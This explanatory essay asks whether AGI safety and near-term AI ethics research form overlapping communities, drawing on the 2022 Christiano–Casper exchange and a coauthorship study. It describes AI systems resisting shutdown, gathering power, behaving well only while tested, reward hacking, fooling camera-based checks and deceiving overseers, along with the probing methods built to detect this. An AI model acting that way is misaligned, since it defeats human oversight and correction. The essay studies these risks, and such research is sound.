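# AI safety and near-term AI application safety: overlapping or disjoint communities?

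## The two groups and what it means for them to overlap

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) includes two broad bodies of work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety is work to prevent catastrophic failures of advanced, general AI systems. An AGI is a system that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. Near-term application safety is work on making AI go well in current uses such as self-driving cars, hiring software and chatbots. AGI safety researchers mostly call their field "AI safety", or sometimes "existential safety", after existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

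People have argued for about a decade over how separate the two are. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described AI experts as split into "futurists", who want attention on long-term AI, and "presentists", who want it on near-term AI. In December 2022 Paul Christiano, an AGI safety researcher, argued in an online post that alignment (the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want) is distinct from its near-term applications. Stephen Casper of MIT replied in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* that the two belong together, and explained in the comments that by "separate" he essentially meant "disjoint".

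### AGI safety

Sam Bowman's 2022 guide for newcomers describes the fear of a future system that reasons and plans far better than people do. Whatever goal it had learned in training, staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it achieve that goal, so it would have reason to resist shutdown and gather power. Bowman's toy example is a machine that computes ever more digits of pi and eventually needs all of the sun's energy. Knowing what people value would not restrain such a system, because it could know this without having any reason to act on it. It could also behave well in every test before release if it understood that it was not yet in a position to do otherwise. Bowman reported a consensus within the field that such risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, with a greater than 10% chance of a global catastrophe.

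Baum traces the worry, which is older than the field, to I. J. Good, an early AI researcher who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until human intelligence was "left far behind". When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to systems for single tasks, and some avoided general AI for fear of losing respectability. The worry returned with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin their history of the field with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects any superintelligence built with current methods to escape control and cause human extinction. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose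 Safety?*, are more critical and follow Gebru and Torres in tracing much of the movement's lineage to eugenics.

Roytburg and Miller credit one paper with turning these philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- It may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects).
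- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask about every object before throwing it out, so it must learn from rare checks by people (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

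The vase example shows what research on such a problem looks like. Nobody can list every object the robot should leave alone, so a designer might penalise change in general by subtracting from the robot's reward the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state $s_i$ and its starting state $s_0$. But the robot would then resist all change, including changes made by the people in the office. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had stood still, because the penalty then covers only changes the robot caused. Standing still can also do damage, though, if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan could count as changing constantly or not at all.

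None of this requires a superintelligence, and that was deliberate. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion, and they expected practical work on accidents to help with both short-term and long-term risks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Bostrom's circle, which it calls the "futurist community", as one of several neighbouring groups, in the same section as researchers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems and researchers on privacy and fairness. Christiano was one of the paper's six authors. So a founding document of AGI safety is also, on its face, a document of near-term application safety, which is a reason to be slightly suspicious of any history that gives the two groups cleanly separate origins.

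AGI safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself. Much of the newest research comes out as preprints and blog posts, so to get a representative sample for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to supplement a peer-reviewed collection with work from 35 labs and individual researchers. Other papers go to the large machine-learning conferences. Bowman's list of places to follow the discussion includes the Alignment Forum website, many private chat groups, and informal events in Berkeley and Oxford. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found close-knit networks with their own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

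### Near-term application safety

Casper counts any challenging problem involving consequential AI and society as a near-term application. His examples are self-driving cars, recommender systems, search engines, AI weapons, cybersecurity, unemployment, bias and fairness in systems that work with people or their data, and the misuse of programs that generate text and images.

Within near-term AI application safety, AI ethics has the clearest identity. This research field centres on fairness, accountability and present social harms. Its best-known case is COMPAS, a program that helps American judges decide whom to release by estimating the risk that a person will commit another crime. As *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for African Americans than for white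 people, meaning that among those who did not go on to reoffend, it more often marked African Americans as dangerous.

The research problem is to work out what a fair program would do instead. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, distinguish individual fairness, under which similar people receive similar treatment, from group fairness, under which acceptance or error rates match across groups. They note that some of these criteria cannot be met together. For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, A and B, and that 50 people in A would reoffend and 20 in B. A program catches 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In A, it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not have reoffended, so the false-positive rate is 20%. In B, it flags 20 people, including 4 of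 the 80 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 5%. A designer who equalises those rates has to give up one of the other equalities. Designers can adjust the data, the training or the outputs, but choosing which equality to aim for is a moral decision.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes a burst of work on the fairness of tests between 1966 and 1976, which produced formal definitions of fairness by subgroup and showed that some of them conflict. The work had largely died out by the end of the 1970s because nobody could settle when to prefer one definition over another. The modern revival dates from about 2011 and owes much to studies of deployed systems; Silva and Oduro name face analysis, health care and search. Roytburg and Miller add critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics to its roots. Another source is machine ethics, the attempt to give machines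 moral rules to follow, though it could equally be counted as a source of AGI safety. Amodei and colleagues cite a proposal, more than twenty years older than their own paper, to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm humans.

Unlike AGI safety, AI ethics has its own conferences. The two main ones, which both began in 2018, are the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) found that most FAccT papers were machine-learning papers about fairness, but that a growing share came from law, ethics and the social sciences.

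Much of Casper's list lies outside all this. Andrus and colleagues describe a further subfield, which they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, whose researchers mainly fear accidents, while fairness researchers fear inequity and AGI safety researchers fear extinction. It grew out of robotics, control theory and the study of human error, and takes some of its practices from aerospace. A typical problem is how an automated car should change lanes. The car follows a plan that predicts what other drivers will do, and a separate safety check takes over if they do something outside the expected range. Baum's presentists likewise include people who worry about military robots, medical systems and lost jobs.

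A study of "AI safety versus AI ethics" therefore covers only part of the question. Roytburg and Miller drew their papers from 12 conferences: four on machine learning in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness and security. None specialises in vehicles, recommender systems, weapons or labour markets. Silva and Oduro sorted papers from ten conferences into four classes, and put the robustness of narrow or deployed models in a class separate from both safety and ethics. That class would include a paper on whether a car's vision system fails in snow, even though this is near-term work and robustness to unfamiliar conditions is one of the five "concrete problems". Leaving such papers out probably makes the two groups look further apart than they are, at least in their methods, but it is hard to guess by how much.

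The word "near-term" is also ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that writers use it for at least four different things, namely how advanced the system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A system can be near-term in one sense but not another. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for generations. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, would drop the near-term/long-term vocabulary because many experts now expect the critical breakthrough within years rather than decades. The term still works if it refers only to AI that people already use, regardless of when the harm comes or how long it lasts.

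### Overlap of what?

Two sets are disjoint when they share no members, and they overlap when they share some but each also has members the other lacks. A single shared member is therefore enough to show that two sets are not strictly disjoint. Häggström reports having aspired for 10 to 15 years to work in both AI ethics and AI safety, and Baum grants that some experts support both the futurist and the presentist claim. The remaining questions are how large the overlap is and what the sets contain.

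One group could also contain the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Under that definition, work on biased hiring software is AI safety, so the fields overlap by definition and no data is needed to show it. But defining the term doesn't show whether the people who study hiring software and the people who study deceptive superintelligence have ever read each other's papers.

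Whether the two groups overlap depends on what we count, and there are at least four options. They overlap in people if the same researchers do both kinds of work, or at least work together. They overlap in problems if both are trying to solve the same things; Roytburg and Miller point out that both worry about opaque models and about reliable human supervision. They overlap in methods if one group uses techniques or findings from the other. They overlap in organisations and money if they share employers, conferences and funders.

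Whether the two groups overlap can depend on what is counted. For example, a team at a car manufacturer might write a program that measures how far a new camera image is from the training images and slows the car down if the distance passes a threshold. An AGI safety group on another continent might then apply the published formula to the internal signals of a language model, hoping to notice when the model does something it never did in training. The two teams have never met or written a paper together, and they have different funders. They overlap in their methods but are disjoint in their people, organisations and money. Whether they work on the same problem depends on how it is described. Both want to detect departures from training, but one wants to prevent collisions and the other wants to catch a model that deceives its makers. A study of citations would find a link between the teams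 that a study of joint authorship would miss.

One commenter on Casper's post had three wishes. The first was for many people to work on important safety issues in current applications, with mutual respect between the communities. The second was for AGI safety researchers to know the work of near-term researchers and be able to build on it. The third was for there still to be a distinct, accessible AGI safety community for the issues peculiar to advanced, general systems. We can check the evidence against these wishes, which require less merging than they may seem to. All three could come true without any researcher belonging to both groups. Respect doesn't require shared members. Usable near-term work requires shared methods, which the imaginary car engineers supplied without knowing it. A distinct community requires only that some people or organisations stay on the AGI safety side.

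Whether the two communities overlap is a separate question from whether they should, though writers on the subject often answer both together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, make the descriptive claim that the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues is a mistake, then discuss what researchers on each side have good reason to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini separate the questions more carefully. They find that the concept of AI safety researchers actually apply often leans towards catastrophic risks from future systems. They then ask which concept would be best, and conclude that researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms should work in closer integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared problems but doubt that the communities themselves should be integrated. They allow that joining them may be neither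 feasible nor desirable, since separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. If they are right, a low count of shared researchers could be a good sign, and anyone who calls it a failure has to show what harm the separation does.

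## The 2022 exchange and its arguments

Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose refusals soon annoyed some users. He wanted to separate a technical problem from the decisions companies make about their products. If developers could reliably build systems that try to do what they want, one company could let its model write sexual content or take sides in politics, and another could forbid both. Customers could pick the product they preferred, and legislators could set limits. Christiano had views on these choices but didn't think it was his job as an alignment researcher to push for them. He pushed only for developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

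He wrote the post because companies were using alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious, and he feared that people who disliked the chatbots might turn against alignment itself. But he did not want alignment researchers to avoid current systems. Existing models already do things their designers don't want, he wrote, and researchers can use them to test their ideas. Honesty interested him most, since it becomes harder to train and more important once a model makes claims that people can't verify.

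One commenter doubted that a technique can be separated so neatly from its uses. If only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, a method that makes AI obey its designers could give those companies enormous power, and people might reasonably object to the method for that reason. Christiano replied that alignment is still distinct from the uses it makes easier, and that anyone who fears those uses should oppose them directly, or oppose AI development, rather than hope that nobody can control AI. He is right that the two are distinct by definition, but that doesn't settle whether a researcher may leave foreseeable uses to other people.

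### Casper's three reasons

Casper disputed none of Christiano's main claims and called his own post a reply but not an objection. He argued against the general notion that existential safety is unrelated to near-term applications, and gave three reasons for people in AGI safety to care about these applications.

First, present harms matter in themselves. Altruistic people already care about health, poverty and animal welfare without asking whether these threaten extinction, and Casper saw no reason to treat harms from narrow AI differently.

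Casper also thought that lessons would carry over, because he found it very hard to imagine society making current applications go well without developing tools and policies that would help when the stakes are higher. Self-driving cars need better ways to notice and handle unfamiliar situations. A good recommender system has to distinguish what people want from what they only seem to want, as when someone keeps clicking on videos they later regret watching. Limiting the harm from AI weapons would require new national and international law, and limiting discrimination would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. Casper even welcomed the resulting bureaucracy, reasoning that if audits and delays reduce existential risk, so does a legal regime that puts obstacles in front of risky systems.

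His last reason was that the AGI safety community needs allies. Many of its critics work on near-term problems and want AI to go better, so he argued that the two groups ought to be on the same side, especially in politics. Casper had recently talked to several sympathetic outsiders who felt that the community dismissed their work, and who had become more hesitant to get involved. A commenter who does deep-learning research agreed and called the community somewhat cliquey.

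Casper thought there was virtually no downside to being more popular, but another commenter suggested one. The commenter argued that the people who build advanced AI are mostly technology enthusiasts, who may see near-term safety advocates as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". AGI safety researchers who want to influence the builders might therefore do better to keep their distance from those advocates. Someone else replied that researchers in AI labs tend to find such positioning vaguely dishonest, and that one should agree with good work and disagree with bad work, whoever did it. The first commenter accepted that rule but expected honest verdicts on AI bias research to be harsh enough to create the distance anyway. By this point their disagreement was about the quality of AI ethics research, and neither gave any evidence about it.

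*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, argues more boldly for an alliance. AGI safety advocates have long worried that if they took up ordinary people's economic concerns, existential risk would drop out of legislation. The article suggests that those concerns may instead put existential risk on the agenda. This claim about coalitions could be true even if the allies shared no research methods.

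### How much of the dispute was verbal

The commenter with the three wishes thought Casper's reasons were broadly true but didn't support his title's claim that existential safety is "not separate" from near-term applications. This objection seems correct for two of the reasons. Present harms could matter a great deal, and the people working on them could be excellent allies, even if the two groups shared no people, problems or methods. Only the argument about lessons is relevant to whether the groups overlap, and it mainly concerns methods and policies.

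The commenter also argued that AGI safety goes a step further than near-term work because it imagines what future systems will be able to do and looks for failures ahead of time. Some questions would be hard to work on without a separate field that does this. The commenter named three:

- Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a machine to have goals and make decisions. A typical puzzle is how a machine should reason about a future version of itself that is smarter than it is.
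- Inner misalignment occurs when training gives a model a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. A program trained in mazes where every exit is green might learn to look for green things, and nobody would notice until it met a maze with a red exit and a green wall.
- Detecting deception means finding out whether a model is misleading the people who oversee it.

Some of these examples support the point better than others. Agent foundations has few obvious uses in current products. But the maze failure can happen in a small program today. Researchers have also since observed deception in deployed language models, so companies that sell such models have their own reasons to study it. And a group can have its own questions without needing a separate community. Number theorists and statisticians, for example, ask different questions and often share a department. The commenter didn't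 explain why AGI safety researchers couldn't do the same, though Christiano gave a reason elsewhere in the exchange.

Casper did not disagree with this comment. He said that he pictured the two kinds of work as a Venn diagram "with healthy overlap", that he was glad AGI safety had its own community, and that it tackled some unique problems. If "separate" means only "disjoint", his title is true but makes a weak claim. Christiano never said that the groups were disjoint. Once Casper explained the word, he and the commenter wanted much the same thing.

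Christiano's title had caused similar confusion. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models), strongly agreed with the post but had first taken its title to mean that alignment is distinct from near-term alignment concerns. Another reader reported the same confusion. Nanda suggested the title "AI Alignment is distinct from how it is used in the near-term" instead. He also said that people make somewhat too much of the long-term/near-term distinction and that he wished the communities would collaborate more.

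Much of the confusion comes from the word "applications". Christiano meant applications of alignment, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests, while Casper meant applications of AI, such as cars and weapons. Christiano drew this distinction in a comment under Casper's post and said that applications of alignment were technically closer to his day-to-day work. Both titles can be true, because a company's policy on sexual content is not part of the alignment problem, but research on that company's chatbot may still help solve the alignment problem.

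### The anomaly detection dispute

Disagreement remained about whether the tools carry over. In a friendly comment, Christiano said he thought some near-future applications of alignment might be among the best things an altruist could work on, and that people who use AI for present purposes were worth helping and learning from. But he wanted to be clear about what he and his organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), were trying to do, and gave mechanistic anomaly detection as an example.

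Ordinary anomaly detection, like the imaginary car manufacturer's camera program, flags unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases where a model produced its output through an unusual internal process, even if the input and output both look normal. Imagine a program that guards a warehouse and reports whether the goods are still there. During training, people can go and check. Two rules would then earn the program the same reward: "report what is true" and "report what a person watching the cameras would believe". The rules give different answers only if something, possibly the program itself, feeds the cameras a false picture. A program following the second rule would then report that the goods are there, as it does on an ordinary day. To catch this, an inspector would have to detect that the program had produced its usual report for a different reason.

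Christiano said that ARC's work was mostly aimed at two problems. One is that an AI might think about the world very differently from people and translate its thoughts by asking what a human would say. The other is that an AI might understand when people are evaluating it and behave differently once it believes it is free to act. He doubted that either was a serious problem for cars. Engineers can get the correct answer to the questions that matter, such as whether there was a pedestrian in the road, and a car's software probably doesn't represent physical reality in such an alien way. Cars also have far more pressing faults. A reviewer who thought ARC was trying to make cars reliable should ask why it didn't just work on the failures that cause the most accidents.

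Christiano therefore feared that people would judge his research by the wrong standard. Some would find his technical decisions strange, and trying to satisfy them would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Others might like the work because they thought it would prevent crashes, and he considered it "kind of dishonest" to win support that way.

Casper, who also worked on interpretability, was surprised. He argued that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning some set of inputs or environments that will make it do bad things. Methods for finding such bugs include probing a model's internal activity, searching automatically for inputs that cause failures, and having people try to provoke bad behaviour. He struggled to think of a method that would find the insidious bugs and miss the others.

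A commenter proposed one, a tool that detects whether a language model is being truthful. The comment linked to a method known as contrast-consistent search, and it helps to look at how the method works. A researcher turns a yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$, which gives the answer "yes", and $x^-$, which gives the answer "no". A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activity on each statement and outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe which statement is true. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small across many pairs:

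$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Researchers hope that a probe with a low total has found the model's own record of what is true, which they can then compare with the model's answers to users.

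The commenter saw little use for detecting deception in a self-driving car, arguing that such a car crashes because some part of its software isn't good enough, not because it could drive safely but chooses not to. Casper answered that detecting deception was only the application of the method, contrastive probing, and that someone could use a similar approach for quite different purposes.

The commenter then distinguished two ways further research might improve probing. It might make contrastive probing more robust whatever the probe is looking for, which would be useful in many fields. Or it might improve probing specifically for truthfulness, perhaps by adding constraints, which would be much less useful for systems with no conception of truthfulness. The commenter thought both were worthwhile and wasn't sure which would do more to reduce existential risk. Casper accepted the distinction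 but still wanted to emphasise the connections to other applications, and thought they had probably found where they differed.

The formula supports each of them in part. It doesn't refer to truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair can produce a low total, including the property of being the statement most people would believe. The technique is therefore general, as Casper said. But for the same reason, a researcher who wants to detect truth rather than popular opinion has to add something that singles out truth, and that addition is the part least likely to help with a camera. Even the general part would need adapting, because a car's vision system doesn't read statements. An engineer would have to build the pairs from something else, perhaps images of the same street with and without a pedestrian.

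Casper's argument about bugs seems too quick. Tools find failures in different ways, even if all misaligned models and all unreliable cars have inputs that make them fail. A program that searches for such inputs can look for crashes as easily as for lies, but a tool that compares a model's internal information with its output can find a fault only if the correct information is there. It would miss the failure if a car's software never detected the pedestrian in the snow. Christiano, arguing the other side, similarly conceded that adversarial evaluation and training (searching for inputs that cause failures, then training on them) was a plausible direction for both ordinary reliability and future systems. He also hoped ARC's methods would solve a broader set of problems.

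Another commenter gave two more reasons to expect limited transfer. First, ARC might need to know only whether a system grasps a simple concept, such as whether the car is on the road, while a manufacturer needs to know whether its system drives more riskily than a person would in particular situations. Second, the concepts of a system that understands the world less well than we do may fit inside ours, while those of a superhuman system may not, so a method built for superhuman systems could be needlessly roundabout for cars. The commenter allowed that cars might pose the same fundamental difficulty, but thought this less likely.

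Most of this argument was about whether AGI safety tools would help with cars, whereas Casper had originally claimed that work on cars would produce lessons for AGI safety. The second wish is likewise for near-term work that AGI safety researchers can use. Christiano could be right that ARC's research is useless to a car manufacturer even if the manufacturer's research is useful to some other AGI safety group.

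He did address the original claim when he discussed two of Casper's other examples. He wrote that almost everything he cared about involved very simple preferences, so inferring the subtleties of human values was not a significant part of his research and progress on recommender systems would help him little. He also thought that regulation suited to catastrophic AI risk would be extremely different from regulation of autonomous weapons or discrimination. Some repurposing might be possible, but he preferred to work on regulation that applied directly to catastrophic risk. These points describe one researcher's agenda, and someone who thinks that future systems will fail because they misread what people want would expect more from work on recommender systems.

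Christiano's point about reviewers also provides the argument that the commenter with the three wishes left out. If every reviewer asked whether a method prevents accidents on today's roads, work on systems that can detect when they are being tested would look pointless, and researchers would gradually leave it. This is a reason for AGI safety to keep some reviewers and funders who judge work by the field's own aims, but not for its researchers to stop reading or talking to people outside it.

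### The prioritisation objection

Other commenters agreed that present harms matter but doubted that AGI safety researchers should spend time on them. They relied on a framework, common in effective altruism, that compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It treats the good that an extra dollar does as a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

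The last factor, neglectedness, can make a large difference. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million, but only a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion. A problem in the larger field would have to be 100 times as important or as tractable for the extra money to do as much good there.

One commenter under Casper's post thought that some near-term problems would pass this test. The best candidates were faults in very widely used products that companies have little incentive to fix, with recommender systems as the obvious example. But near-term problems are often prominent and politically charged, which makes them harder to evaluate. The commenter added that saying effective altruists shouldn't put additional effort into an area doesn't mean the area is unimportant, and called work to make systems less racist and less deceptive "pretty great".

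Casper agreed with the substance, though he thought autonomous weapons were probably at least as important as recommender systems. He wrote that if the intrinsic importance of present harms were the only reason to work on them, they would be like many other worthy causes that are probably not among the most impactful. He considered their intrinsic importance "icing on the cake" in addition to the lessons and allies gained from the work. The commenter replied that Casper should then have put this reason last. In another comment, Casper agreed that the standard should be low for making allies in other disciplines and high for choosing what to fund.

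A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Casper's post sharpened the objection. The reasons for prioritising long-term safety have little to do with the reasons for prioritising near-term safety, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the two were about equally important. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims they are, but Casper had not, and after his concession his case depends on his other two arguments. For someone whose priority is preventing extinction, those arguments succeed only if near-term work teaches more, or wins more allies, than the same effort spent directly on AGI safety would. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate whether it does.

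The objection also applies only to how people with certain moral priorities should use their next hour or dollar. It gives people with other priorities no reason to leave near-term work, and it has little bearing on the first wish, because the people who work on current applications needn't come from AGI safety.

### Proposals before the exchange

Most of these arguments had precedents. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had called for bridges between the two sets of concerns in 2019. A year earlier, in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AGI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna had considered whether the two sides were competing for media attention, funding or talent. She found a conflict only over media attention, and thought the coverage of superintelligence was so bad that she would have been happy for journalists to write about today's systems instead.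 She described funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because donors to AGI safety were unlikely to pay for work that didn't apply to advanced systems. She also thought AGI safety was still too small to drain talent from other fields, and that people who cared most about social justice would tend to choose algorithmic bias anyway.

Krakovna concluded that the two groups were natural allies, and she named interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) as problems they shared. Her argument that they didn't compete depends on their being largely disjoint, with different donors and different recruits. If the groups began to share funders and hire from the same pool, as many advocates of closer ties would like, competition would become more likely. Her estimate of the talent drain also depended on how small the field was in 2018.

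Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that many of the quarrels came from people misreading each other. In one of their examples, from 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and took this as an answer to Bostrom. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was near. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to work on the problem now. Prunkl and Whittlestone advised researchers to state such assumptions openly, and to say whether "long-term" describes an AI system's capabilities or its effects. The same advice would have helped both authors in the 2022 exchange, where the ambiguous word was "applications".

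Plotting capabilities against effects also reveals work that the usual two camps leave out. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research among the medium- and long-term effects of current and near-future systems, an area they considered neglected. One example is whether software that needs large amounts of data is permanently changing what people expect of privacy. Someone counting "near-term" and "long-term" researchers could put such work on either side.

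Clearer language wouldn't remove the deeper disagreements, but *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed a way for the groups to act together despite them. Stix and Maas borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, in which people adopt a shared policy for different reasons and leave the argument about those reasons for later. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might support limits on publishing dangerous AI research, one because criminals could use it against vulnerable people and the other because it fears the open development of advanced AI. Stix and Maas suggested similar agreements on military AI, disinformation and technologies that let authorities shape what people see and believe.

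Their historical evidence is suggestive but thin. A public feud between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left a caricature of their field. By contrast, biologists and lawyers who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three chosen cases can't show that unity causes success, because a community may unite more easily when the problem is easier to solve.

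Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement can break down without warning because nobody has worked out its limits, stop a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy, or be so vague that it commits nobody to anything. Suppose both groups back a law that requires companies to test AI systems before release. They may disagree once legislators ask which systems and which tests, because one group wants discrimination tests for every hiring program, however simple, and the other wants tests for dangerous abilities in the few most powerful models. Such disagreements are to be expected if, as Christiano remarked, the two kinds of regulation are extremely different. The proposal works best where the same concrete rule serves both aims, as a limit on autonomous weapons might. It doesn't require the communities to merge, and Stix and Maas thought that a diversity of views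 was generally good for a field.

They also identified a disagreement underlying Casper's argument about lessons. Some researchers see the failures of current models as small-scale examples of future alignment problems. Others think this extrapolation is unwarranted, in which case we can learn little about a superintelligence from a well-behaved recommender system.

### Existential risk without AGI

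The arguments so far treat present-day AI as a source of lessons or allies for existential safety. A stronger claim is that present-day AI can itself raise existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) centres on the "existential risk factor", a term from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be able to destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

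To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 3% if there is a great-power war and 1% if there isn't, and that the chance of war is 20%. The total risk is $0.2 \times 3\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.4\%$. If AI raises the chance of war to 40%, the total risk rises to 1.8%, even if no AI system tries to harm anyone.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several such pathways in which AI shifts power. The belief that America and China are in an AI race could discourage them from cooperating, tempt developers to skimp on safety and increase spending on autonomous weapons. Technology companies have become large enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance software gives states more knowledge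 of their citizens and more power over them. A second group of pathways involves the security and reliability of information.

These are hypotheses about causes, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how much each adds to existential risk, so the prioritisation objection still applies. Working on a factor that raises the total risk by a hundredth of a percentage point may be a poor use of an AGI safety researcher's time. The argument is also much stronger for some near-term problems than for others. It is easier to see how an arms race could lead to nuclear war than how a biased hiring program could lead to the end of civilisation.

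The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later took the idea further by distinguishing decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and overwhelming, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe current AI as mostly making familiar dangers such as nuclear war more likely, whereas Kasirzadeh treats the build-up of ordinary harms as itself a route to catastrophe. On that view, someone who works to reduce those harms is also working on existential risk, whether or not they think of it that way.

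If this is right, the two groups share a problem as well as some methods, because existential risk is a broader category than AGI safety. Someone who protects elections from automated disinformation may be reducing existential risk, but this does nothing to stop an advanced system from deceiving its makers. Accumulative risk gives AGI safety researchers who worry about existential risk a reason to take near-term work seriously, but it doesn't change the technical problem that Christiano described.

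## Who writes papers with whom

Casper and Christiano argued about how far the two groups overlap, but neither counted researchers. Roytburg and Miller did, in what they call the first large-scale study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and they concluded that there is a "schism". In their data, researchers do mostly write papers with people who lean toward the same field. But about half of those who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both fields, and some of the study's most alarming figures would be much the same if researchers had been assigned to the two groups at random.

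### How the study sorted papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then read surveys of AI safety and AI ethics and wrote a list of keywords for each field, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "shutdown problem" and "jailbreaking", and the ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing" and "hate speech". Of the papers collected, 11,831 matched at least one keyword.

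The keyword lists matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. So they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each remaining title and abstract and judge whether the paper's main contribution belonged to either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

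Each paper then got a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety keywords matched}}{\text{safety keywords matched} + \text{ethics keywords matched}}$$

A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and one with any score in between is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, based on all of that person's papers. Someone with nine papers on jailbreaking and one on hate speech is therefore a mixed author.

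### Three answers from one table

Two standard formulas measure how much two groups overlap. If $S$ is the safety group and $E$ is the ethics group, the Jaccard index divides the shared members by all members, and the overlap coefficient divides the shared members by the size of the smaller group:

$$J = \frac{|S \cap E|}{|S \cup E|} \qquad\qquad O = \frac{|S \cap E|}{\min(|S|, |E|)}$$

The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient can differ widely. If all 50 members of a chess club also belong to a sports association with 1,000 members, the Jaccard index is 5% and the overlap coefficient is 100%.

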